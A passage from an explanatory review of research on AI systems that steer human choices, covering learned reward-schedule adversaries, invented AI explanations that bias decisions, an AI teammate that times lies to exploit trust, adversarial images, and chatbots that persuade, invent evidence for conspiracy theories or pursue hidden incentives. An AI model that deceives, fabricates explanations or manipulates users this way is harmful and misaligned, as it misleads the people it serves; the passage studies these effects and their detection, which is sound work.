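Like a program that practises on Centaur, an adversary may learn to exploit mistakes in its model instead of weaknesses in people. The risk is greatest in situations that were rare or absent in the training data. Suppose each side of the two-option task had paid at random a quarter of the time in that data. The chance that a given side paid in six particular rounds in a row would be only 1 in 4,096. The learner model would have to extrapolate to predict how people react to such a run, which an adversary might arrange. Researchers call the resulting error extrapolation error.

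The trust game carried an obvious risk of this kind because the people in the training data had met only random repayments, never a trustee who built up their trust in order to exploit it. People who notice that a trustee is following a plan may react very differently than they would to random repayments.

Both trust-game adversaries still worked, but slightly less well on people than on the learner model. In the two-option task, the gain over 50% was about a quarter smaller with people than in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the training and test groups may have differed. Extrapolation error could also have contributed, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

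They kept their networks small partly to limit the problem. If the first attempt fails, they propose adding the new participants' responses to the data, retraining the learner model, training a new adversary, and repeating. They expect this to work in many cases but have not shown that it does. It would be slow in a laboratory, but in an app with many daily users, each round of steering would automatically produce the data for the next.

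### How choices change under an adversary

The learner models in these experiments predict choices but do not show what the adversary changed. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues studied the same kinds of two-option and go/no-go tasks using tiny recurrent networks like those of Ji-An and colleagues. They chose networks with four hidden units and examined the networks' resting points, where a preference settles if the same event keeps happening.

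George and colleagues measured preference in log-odds, where 0 means indifference. In the two-option task, the resting point for unrewarded choices of one option moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary. If positive numbers mean a preference for that option, a player who kept choosing it without reward would settle at a 75% chance of picking it again under the adversary, compared with 44% normally. They report no detectable shift in the resting points for rewarded choices.

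The adversary seems to have worked mainly by changing what happens after a failure. This fits the tactic of rewarding players only some of the time, since a player used to gaps between rewards has less reason to leave after another gap.

It is less clear that the way people learn changed. The adversary controls when failures occur, and it may allow them mostly when a player already prefers the target. The training data from those games would then contain failures in different circumstances than data from ordinary games, and the fitted network's resting points could differ for that reason alone.

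In the go/no-go task, the resting point for the rare images changed from −2.81 to +1.32, and the one for the common images split into several unstable points, from which a small disturbance would push a player away. Yet people in Dezfouli and colleagues' version of the task made only about two more errors out of 350. A resting point describes what would happen if the same event were repeated endlessly. In a real session, the images keep changing, so behaviour may never get close to it.

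### Who is susceptible, and how to audit a platform

George and colleagues also found that a person's baseline resting point predicted how susceptible they were to the adversary, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation between people. About 36% of people resisted the adversary, and they were nearly indifferent at baseline.

Some of that correlation may be a statistical artefact. If the researchers measured susceptibility as the change from a person's own baseline, a random error that makes the baseline too low also makes the change look larger. The reported slope of −0.86 would fit this explanation. If people's end points under the adversary were unrelated to their baselines, the slope would be −1, because change is the end point minus the baseline. Only a test that predicts people's later choices from an independent baseline could settle this.

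George and colleagues used these results to propose a way to detect hidden steering. An auditor would fit a tiny network to the log of each user's choices and rewards, extract the resting point after unrewarded choices, and compare it with the range found in ordinary use. If users' resting points had drifted outside that range, the auditor would treat the drift as evidence that the platform was using rewards to steer them.

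The auditor would first need data on ordinary use, which may be hard to find for an app whose company has always adjusted its rewards. The auditor would also need a long record of each user's choices, since small networks take hundreds of choices to fit even with pooled data. And a drift could have an innocent cause, such as a new version of a game. If the auditor flagged the most extreme 5% of the ordinary range, a platform with a million users and no steering would produce 50,000 flags. An unusual number of flags across a platform would be stronger evidence of steering than a flag on any one person.

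George and colleagues suggest that the method could detect drift before effects on behaviour become observable. But the network learns only from behaviour, so the resting point can move only if behaviour has already changed in some way. The method might still reveal a change in how people react to failure before it shows up in how often they choose each option.

An auditor who could also see the rewards users never collected would have an easier task. In Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, the two sides had equal total rewards, but the adversary repeatedly assigned one side's rewards to rounds in which people were unlikely to pick it. An auditor with a complete log of assigned rewards could see that pattern without modeling the user's mind. Normally only the platform would have such a log, so outsiders would need its cooperation or a legal right to inspect it.

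### False reasons from an AI adviser

A designer can adjust explanations as well as rewards. Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), left an AI model's recommendations unchanged and altered the explanations shown with them. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. The explanations scored how much each feature, such as age or number of earlier crimes, had contributed to the model's recommendation.

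For each task, the researchers collected 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people. They trained a small network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. It predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task. They then used the network to search for the explanation that would make a chosen decision most likely.

The search started from random numbers and did not use the AI model, so the explanations it produced were made up. Their scores only had to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation. For example, if the AI predicted that a defendant would reoffend, the search could move all the weight from earlier crimes to age, as long as the total still pointed towards reoffending.

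The harmful version was meant to bias decisions against particular groups. Li and Yin compared 310 people who saw the invented explanations with others who saw explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. They measured fairness as the difference in error rates between groups. For instance, if, among defendants who did not reoffend, people wrongly predict reoffending for 20% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants, the difference is 15 percentage points.

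| Question | Decisions the invented explanations aimed for | Evidence that decisions became less fair |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | yes for men, no for women | p < 0.05 |
| Will this defendant reoffend? | yes for Black defendants, no for white defendants | p < 0.05 |
| Is this text biased? | yes if it leans Democratic, no if it leans Republican | p < 0.01 |
| Is this text toxic? | yes if it targets white people, no if it targets Black people | p < 0.1 |

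A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the explanations had no effect. The evidence for the toxicity task is therefore weak. In each of the other three tasks, the effect was significant on one of the two fairness measures. This was the difference in false positives for income and reoffending, and the difference in false negatives for biased text.

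People rated the invented explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The ratings are indirect evidence of this, since a person can find an explanation useful and still say it seems suspicious if asked. But most people could not check the scores, because they never saw inside the AI model.

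In a benign version, the researchers used explanations to steer people towards the decision that combined human and AI judgement would recommend. These explanations significantly improved accuracy in three tasks. They made no significant difference in the toxic text task, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. The benign explanations were made up, just like the harmful ones, so they count as manipulation under a definition that includes deception, even where they improved decisions.

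The study does not establish how much the behaviour model contributed to the harmful effects. Li and Yin compared its explanations with standard ones, but not with misleading explanations written by a person or generated by a simple rule, such as always stressing whatever counts against the disfavoured group. Earlier researchers had misled people by altering explanations by hand. The behaviour model automates this and can tailor an explanation to each case, which matters when someone wants to influence thousands of cases.

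### An untrustworthy teammate

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an adversary that influenced people through its answers and the trust it had built up. Twenty-five teams of three university students, each team with an AI assistant, answered 25 trivia questions. In each round, the students answered individually, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question, and divided 100 influence points among themselves and the AI. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so a team that gave the AI 40 points lost those 40 if the AI was wrong.

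In the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. After that, it began to choose its answers to lower the team's score, without telling the students. A wrong answer does damage only if the students trust the AI, and each wrong answer reduces that trust, so the AI needed a model of how trust changes.

The researchers tried two such models. One came from psychology and based trust on how often each teammate had been right and wrong. In a simple version with equal weight on successes and failures, expected trust is

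(1 + number right) / (2 + number right + number wrong)

An AI that has been right 7 times and wrong 3 times has an expected trust of 8/12, or 67%. One more wrong answer lowers this to 8/13, or 62%, so an AI with a good record loses fairly little trust by lying once. The other model was a small neural network trained on how people in earlier teams had shared out their points.

The adversarial AI used one of these models to plan when to lie, but the researchers wrote the rule for how to lie. Under that rule, the AI gave the same answer as the most accurate student so far if that student was wrong. If all three students were right, the AI gave the right answer too.

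*Learning to Lie* reports that team scores fell by 15% with the psychological model and 24% with the neural network. The 24% drop was statistically significant (p < 0.01), as was the difference between the two drops (p < 0.05), but the 15% drop was not. Both figures are rough because one group had 12 teams and the other had 13. Teams chose a similar mix of easy, medium and hard questions before and during the attack, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the lower scores.

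Musaffar and colleagues did not test an AI that gave equally many wrong answers at random times. A team that trusts its assistant will lose points whenever the assistant becomes less accurate, so without that test it is hard to say how much the planning mattered. The larger drop with the neural network suggests that a better model of trust helps, but the two adversaries also differed in what they were trained to maximise and in how far ahead they planned. In the final version of the paper, Musaffar and colleagues also say that the psychological model predicts how people rate their teammates nearly as well as the network does.

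The students did become suspicious, and under the neural-network attack they gave the AI's answers fewer and fewer points, though Musaffar and colleagues note that this happened only after significant harm. They did not learn to give more points to their best teammate. The researchers think their attack would be largely ineffective in real settings. It depends on finding out quickly who was right, which outside a trivia game often takes months, if it happens at all.

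*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) used records from these games to test whether language models could detect a hostile AI teammate. The models were given the teams' chat, answer choices and points, but not the trivia questions. With ten rounds of play, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 identified whether the AI was helpful or hostile with 81% and 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Five rounds gave almost the same accuracy. With only one round, every model labeled every AI helpful unless it had been trained further on examples from the game. A smaller model, trained on 50 such examples and set to flag an AI as hostile after three suspicious rounds, was about 78% accurate.

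The detectors may have relied partly on the students' own suspicion, because the input included how many points the students gave the AI, and those points fell as the attack went on. If so, the detectors would be least useful against an adversary that people still trusted. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo also warn that an adversary could train against the detector and learn to look cooperative. They tested the detectors only on recorded games, so it is unknown whether a warning during play would have protected a team.

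## Do machine-found techniques beat those that humans design?

In the one task where both people and a learning program have tried to steer players' choices, they did about equally well. The task comes from an academic contest, the Choice Engineering Competition. The winning entry, a hand-written program based on one psychological idea, got players to pick the target option 69.8% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues' learning program reached 70%.

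### The rules of the competition

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the contest to compare two ways of influencing people. A choice architect relies on qualitative principles, such as the lasting effect of first impressions. A choice engineer uses a quantitative model of how likely a person is to pick each option after any history of choices and rewards. The engineer then searches for the design that works best on that model.

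Players choose between two options 100 times, in a game that Dezfouli and colleagues later borrowed. Each option has exactly 25 one-cent rewards assigned to it. The design with the highest average share of choices for the target option wins. In the static track, designers fix every reward in advance. In the dynamic track, they submit a program that assigns the next round's rewards based on the player's choices so far.

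There are about 6 × 10^46 possible fixed schedules. An architect might put the target's rewards at the start and the other side's at the end, while an engineer can have a computer search for something better. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated this by simulating a player who follows Q-learning, the standard rule for learning from reward. The table shows how often this player picked the target.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Adapts to the player |
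|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, the other side's last | 55% | – |
| Optimised for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for CATIE, a different model of choice | 53% | 52% |

An engineer with the right model easily beat the simple hand-made schedule, but an engineer with the wrong model did slightly worse than that schedule. With real players, nobody knew in advance which model was right.

### A behavioural model wins among fixed schedules

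The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk, assigning more of them to the entries that were doing well. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concluded that choice engineering was the most successful method.

The best schedule in their comparison used CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), a model Ori Plonsky designed with Ido Erev, one of the psychologists behind BEAST. CATIE combines several tendencies, such as repeating the last choice and occasionally trying the other option. According to *Beyond intuition*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

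The schedule optimised for Q-learning beat the CATIE schedule on the simulated Q-learner but lost to it with real players, which suggests that CATIE describes people better. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein propose using such contests to compare models. A model that fits old data well may still fail when someone uses it to design a new situation.

### A hand-written program wins overall

RaCaS, short for Regularity as Carrot and Stick, had the highest score in either track. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes it in detail. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers recalls that the idea came from testing fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers therefore wrote a program that gives players a pattern to work out.

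In the first 11 rounds, every second choice of the target is rewarded. Rewards then become less frequent in steps, until only every fifth choice is rewarded between rounds 41 and 60, and become more frequent again after that. If the player tries the other side, the pattern stops and resumes only once they have committed to the target again. Ten unrewarded choices in a row trigger an easier pattern.

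RaCaS hides many of the other side's 25 rewards by placing them in rounds when the target also has a reward. A player who has spotted the pattern has little reason to leave the target in those rounds. RaCaS places any remaining rewards in the final rounds.

Players chose the target 70.4% of the time with one version of the program and 69.2% with a nearly identical version, for an average of 69.8% across 262 players. This is a large effect, with a Cohen's d of 1.16, which here is the distance between the average and an even split, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much players differ). The standard deviation was therefore about 17 percentage points, so some players hardly responded while others chose the target almost every time.

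RaCaS also cost its players money. They found about 25.4 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Players assigned to other designs typically found at least three more. RaCaS players who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest, partly because they came across the leftover rewards near the end.

It is less clear that people were drawn to the pattern itself. About three-quarters of the rewards that players found were on the target side, where they made 70% of their choices. Players were therefore rewarded somewhat more often when they chose the target, roughly 27% of the time against 21% for the other side. Someone who cared only about rewards would also have come to prefer it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the appeal of predictability from a sense of control or a dislike of uncertainty.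 A version with the same number of rewards at irregular intervals would be a useful comparison.

Whatever the mechanism, the technique resembles some used in everyday life. Animal trainers often increase in steps the number of responses needed for each reward, and a café's loyalty card offers a reward after a set number of purchases, which loses its value if the customer goes elsewhere.

### Why the two papers draw opposite lessons

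Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein take the contest as proof of concept that quantitative models can engineer behaviour. RaCaS beat every other entry, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude from this that psychological insight can still achieve things the standard models can't.

The results mostly don't conflict, because they come from two different tracks. CATIE beat other fixed schedules. RaCaS could react to each player, which is a big advantage because a program that sees a player's choices can always ignore them and use the best fixed schedule. In the simulation with the right model, adapting to the player raised target choices from 64% to 70%. RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by about 5 points, so adapting could account for its entire lead. To test whether attraction to patterns is a better guide to people than CATIE, researchers would need to compare RaCaS with a well-tuned program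 that uses CATIE and adapts to players in the same way.

The static track does not clearly favour engineering either. RaCaS's designers also entered a fixed schedule made by hand. It placed the target's rewards early and many of the other side's rewards just after the target had given one, since people seldom switch straight after a win. *Behind RaCaS* reports that this schedule got about 64%, not significantly different from the winner. The press release's claim that CATIE beat intuition can still be true if it refers to the intuitive schedules as a group.

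Psychologists wrote the CATIE model, and a computer then searched for a schedule that would exploit it. The learned adversary is the only one of these designs in which a network also supplied the model of the player.

| Design | Model of the player | Placement of rewards | Adapts? | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made fixed schedule | human intuition | by hand | no | about 64% |
| Best fixed schedule (CATIE) | written by psychologists | computer search | no | about 65% |
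| RaCaS | human intuition | hand-written rules | yes | 69.8% |
| Learned adversary | trained network | trained program | yes | 70% |

The figure for CATIE is an estimate. AlphaGalileo gives no percentages, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report how much each version of RaCaS outperformed the best fixed schedule, and both gaps imply a figure of about 65% for that schedule.

### How close is 69.8% to 70%?

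RaCaS and the learned adversary were never compared directly, but they were tested on almost the same task. Dezfouli and colleagues built their experiment on the competition's software, with changes to the introductory pages and to how the task obtained its rewards. They trained their learner model on choices that the organisers had released to help entrants. Both experiments used Mechanical Turk workers, but at different times, so the pool of workers may have changed.

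Chance could also hide a real difference. If the learned adversary's 157 players varied as much as the RaCaS players did, the margin of error on the gap between the two averages would be a little over 3 percentage points, so either program could be better by that much. A 10-point difference is unlikely given these data.

Both methods might be able to score higher. RaCaS's designers describe several of its settings as arbitrary and expect tuning to improve it. Dezfouli and colleagues could have retrained their adversary on the new players' responses. If both methods did level off at around 70%, inattentive players might be one reason, since no schedule can steer someone who clicks at random.

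The two programs also share some tactics. Both establish the target early, make its rewards less frequent, and use up the other side's rewards when the player is unlikely to see them. So the network mostly found tactics that two graduate students had also thought of, but it didn't need their insight. Dezfouli and colleagues also used the same general method for a test of self-control and a trust game, while RaCaS's designers would have needed new ideas for each.

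This makes the learned method attractive even if it never beats a talented designer. A company with records of a million customers could train an adversary for each of a hundred products, but could hardly hire a team to study each one. It would still have to test whether the results held outside a game with one-cent rewards.

### What happens to human techniques outside the laboratory

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their result with the disappointing evidence on nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, such as making organ donation the default. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues of 447 effects from 212 publications found an average Cohen's d of 0.43. But researchers are more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked than of nudges that failed, which inflates the average. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this in *No evidence for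 nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and got an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

Maier and colleagues note that although the average effect is near zero, effects vary enough for some nudges to work. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the effects in the data are positive, so a symmetrical curve centred near zero requires many unpublished negative ones. The data would look similar if most nudges did very little, a few worked well, and hardly any backfired.

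Trials by government nudge units are more informative here because researchers had access to the full record, including the failures. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* cites a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, in which nudges increased take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals but only 1.4 points in 126 trials by two such units. The smaller effect was still statistically reliable. The estimated effects of incentives and other ways of changing behaviour shrink too. Kaiser and colleagues analysed 269 meta-analyses in a paper listed in New Economics Papers (2025) and found that the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction for publication bias.

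RaCaS's effect size of 1.16 is almost thirty times the 0.04 for nudges, but the two aren't directly comparable. Players had no reason to prefer either side at the start, and RaCaS was used on them over a hundred rounds. Most nudges are used once, on a decision that people may already have a view on. Cohen's d also depends on how much people's results vary. Replication Index gives the example of a cafeteria that served larger portions on some days. The effect was 3.08 when researchers measured how much of the main dish people ate, which varied little because everyone who finished it got the same score. It was about 0.80 when they measured the calories in the whole meal.

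The nudge record is more useful as a warning that the effects of machine-found techniques may well shrink as much as those of nudges did. Machine-found techniques have had a handful of laboratory successes, but there is no full record of trials in ordinary life.

Machines could also take advantage of the variation among nudges. Replication Index calculates that the true effects in the model of Maier and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If those effects follow a bell curve centred on 0.04, roughly one nudge in six has an effect above 0.34. A program that could pick out those nudges, or match each nudge to the people it works on, might achieve much larger effects without inventing new ones.

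### Image changes that no human designed

In perception, machines have found a way to influence people that doesn't resemble any existing technique. It began as an attack on image-recognition networks. To make a network mistake a cat for a dog, a program calculates how each pixel affects the network's output, then changes every pixel slightly to make "dog" more likely. People usually see the same cat with some noise. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and many assumed they had no effect on people.

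Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image changes that fool neural networks also fool people, using 38 participants. They could not calculate how each pixel affects a human brain, so they blurred the images roughly as the eye does and computed changes that fooled ten networks at once. They then showed each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked people to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

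The changes caused more mistakes than the same changes flipped upside down, so the extra errors weren't simply due to noise. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the program had altered the image to make the networks more likely to label it a dog. People chose the targeted answer more often than chance would predict. But the changes were large enough to notice, and people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object.

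*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used much fainter changes. The program altered one copy of a picture, for example of an omelette, towards "cat" and another copy towards a different object, such as a truck. People saw both copies and had to say which looked more like a cat. The preferred copy depended on which object the researchers asked about, so people weren't just choosing the clearer picture.

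The faintest changes were at most 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. With these, people chose the copy that the program had altered towards the named object 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network that the program had not used to compute the changes chose that copy 85.3% of the time. When changes of up to 16 steps were included, people's average rose to about 56%.

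Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the human effect is so small. Inattention probably plays a minor part. More importantly, human vision develops in a richer environment than a collection of still photographs. It serves many purposes besides naming objects, represents depth and separate objects, and has many feedback connections that most image networks lack. Under normal conditions, people recognize the omelette so easily that a faint hint of a cat doesn't change what they call it. The researchers could detect the hint's effect only by asking a question that recognizing the omelette didn't help answer.

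*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives reason for caution about even this small effect. It found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images fell almost to chance after its researchers controlled for cues such as colour and for the answer choices offered. However, that study used earlier, less subtle kinds of image, and the paired copies used by Veerabadran and colleagues rule out some of those cues.

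The faint changes are nevertheless the clearest case so far of a machine finding something that human designers had missed. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 adjustable numbers, and no artist could work out by hand which tiny adjustments make a picture of an omelette look slightly more like a cat. A reward schedule has only 200 yes-or-no entries, and people have strong intuitions about rewards. Machines may therefore have a larger advantage where a design has many small parts and people have no intuition for what each one does.

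Better models might also strengthen the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues altered images using two types of network and asked people which version looked more like a named object. People clearly favoured the versions made with the type of network that relies more on shape, as human vision does.

A shift of two choices in a hundred is useless for influencing any one person, but it could matter to a website that shows a picture to millions. So far, the experiments have tested what people think a picture looks like, not what they buy or whom they vote for. Both teams raise the possibility of making a politician's photograph seem more trustworthy, but neither tested it, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether such changes can affect impressions like trust at all.

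## Do persuasive chatbots use new techniques or known ones?

People have practised persuading each other with words for thousands of years, so machines probably have less left to discover in language than in the pixels of a photograph. Chatbots now change minds more than skilled human persuaders do, but they seem to rely mostly on a familiar debating method, which is to give many facts, or claims that sound like facts. They do this faster than anyone can type.

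### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI.

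The table shows how many points further each group moved people than a chat about a neutral topic did.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, which tested everyone in the table except the canvassers, the researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people, and none was as large as the AI's average effect.

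When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### AI at human speed

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds on average before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

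This result is the most direct evidence on whether chatbots use new techniques. The slowed AI still had everything that language models have learned about people. If it could use a psychological trick that debaters didn't know, and the trick worked in short messages, it should have kept part of its lead. The experiment can't rule out a trick that needs long messages, because the slowed AI couldn't have used one.

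Forty-three of the debaters also received coaching in two four-hour sessions. They used a tool that let them argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They gained 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. If the AI had relied on a simple trick, some of the world's best debaters would have had a good opportunity to spot and copy it.

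The researchers think the AI's advantage comes from the number of checkable claims it makes. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of claims counts equally. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7.

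But the number of claims doesn't fully explain the tie. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they still made only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive on average. Regressions comparing people and AI at the same number of claims were inconclusive. People were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI when the slowed AI was included and 0.9 points less persuasive when it was left out, and neither difference was statistically significant. There is little sign that the AI chose or worded its claims better than a champion debater would.

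Nobody knows why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument a particular person cares about, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last of these clearly bypasses reasoning. None of these mechanisms is new. Debaters call an extreme version of the tactic a Gish gallop, in which a speaker makes so many points that the opponent can't answer them all.

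The evidence that the number of claims matters is also weaker than the evidence that speed and length together matter. The researchers randomly assigned people to a fast or a slow AI, changing speed and length at the same time, but they did not randomly assign the number of claims.

### Raising money

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI was therefore about three times as effective, though the ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

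Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Charities have done this for decades. Participants also said that the AI did more than the canvassers to help them plan a donation and to lead them from small commitments to larger ones, both familiar sales methods. But they rated the AI higher on all seven mechanisms they were asked about, so some may have given it high marks for everything just because they felt convinced.

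The cause is less certain here than in the policy discussions, because the researchers did not test a slowed AI. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so something other than volume may explain part of the gap in donations. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 to divide, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

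### Does it help to name a strategy?

The debater study's instruction to provide information came from a larger study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They gave the models one of eight prompts at random. One prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Six described an established strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values, and the last described all six and let the model choose.

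The plain prompt moved people by 8.34 points, and a prompt to give facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. No other prompt, including the one that offered every strategy, beat the plain one by more than about 1.4 points. Two prompts did worse than the plain one. One told the model to appeal to the listener's values, and the other told it to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Naming a strategy therefore helped mainly when the strategy was to give more information. Language models are trained on a great deal of persuasive writing, and a plain request presumably already draws on it.

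Tailoring arguments to the listener also helped very little, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases age, gender, political ideology and other traits. In slot-machine tasks, networks did benefit from knowing who was choosing, but they had learned from many of that person's earlier choices. A model with a long record of what had changed someone's mind might do better than one that knows their age and political ideology.

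Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across models, prompts and training methods, and 75% among models that AI companies had trained for general use. Some of the remaining variation could be due to persuasive techniques that nobody has identified.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested three assistants with 233 participants, who each discussed financial and emotional problems with one of them. One assistant was neutral, one had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and one had the same incentive along with explicit manipulation strategies. Compared with people who used the neutral assistant, people who used either manipulative assistant rated the harmful options 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher and the best options 0.54 to 0.84 lower.

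The assistant therefore needed only a hidden goal to mislead people, not a list of strategies, though it may well have used the strategies on that list anyway. This is clearer evidence of harm than the political experiments provide, because people moved towards options that were worse for them.

### True facts and false ones

If chatbots persuade people by presenting many apparent facts, false ones should work too, as long as people can't tell the difference. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the table shows how belief changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

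| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the AI promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. The instruction reduced its effectiveness at promoting them by almost two-thirds and hardly affected debunking. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory at all, where people's belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, the AI's effect was about 64% as large as it was without the instruction.

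A chatbot could still mislead people with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Psychologists call this paltering. It is an old technique, and a fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time will miss it.

Lying does not generally seem to make chatbots more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and the model made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. On most political questions, both sides have plenty of true facts to cite. Fewer true facts support a false conspiracy theory, which may be why being accurate reduced the AI's persuasiveness so much more in the conspiracy experiments.

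People are also poor at noticing falsehoods during a conversation. In the debater study, whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one.

In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four later models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude had the largest effect, and 41% of its claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that more lying means more persuasion.

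People were more careful about what they would say in public. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of a theory by 24 percentage points, while promoting a theory raised it by less than 10 points with every model. People also remained open to counter-evidence. When an AI corrected the false claims straight after the conversation, they ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start.

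### An honest assistant with a preference

Most people who use chatbots want help with a task, not a debate. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a randomised trial of AI influence during such tasks. Fifty professional analysts used Anthropic's coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand it or end it.

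Before making a final recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. One example was whether to measure a farm's success by its yield per hectare or by its yield relative to costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

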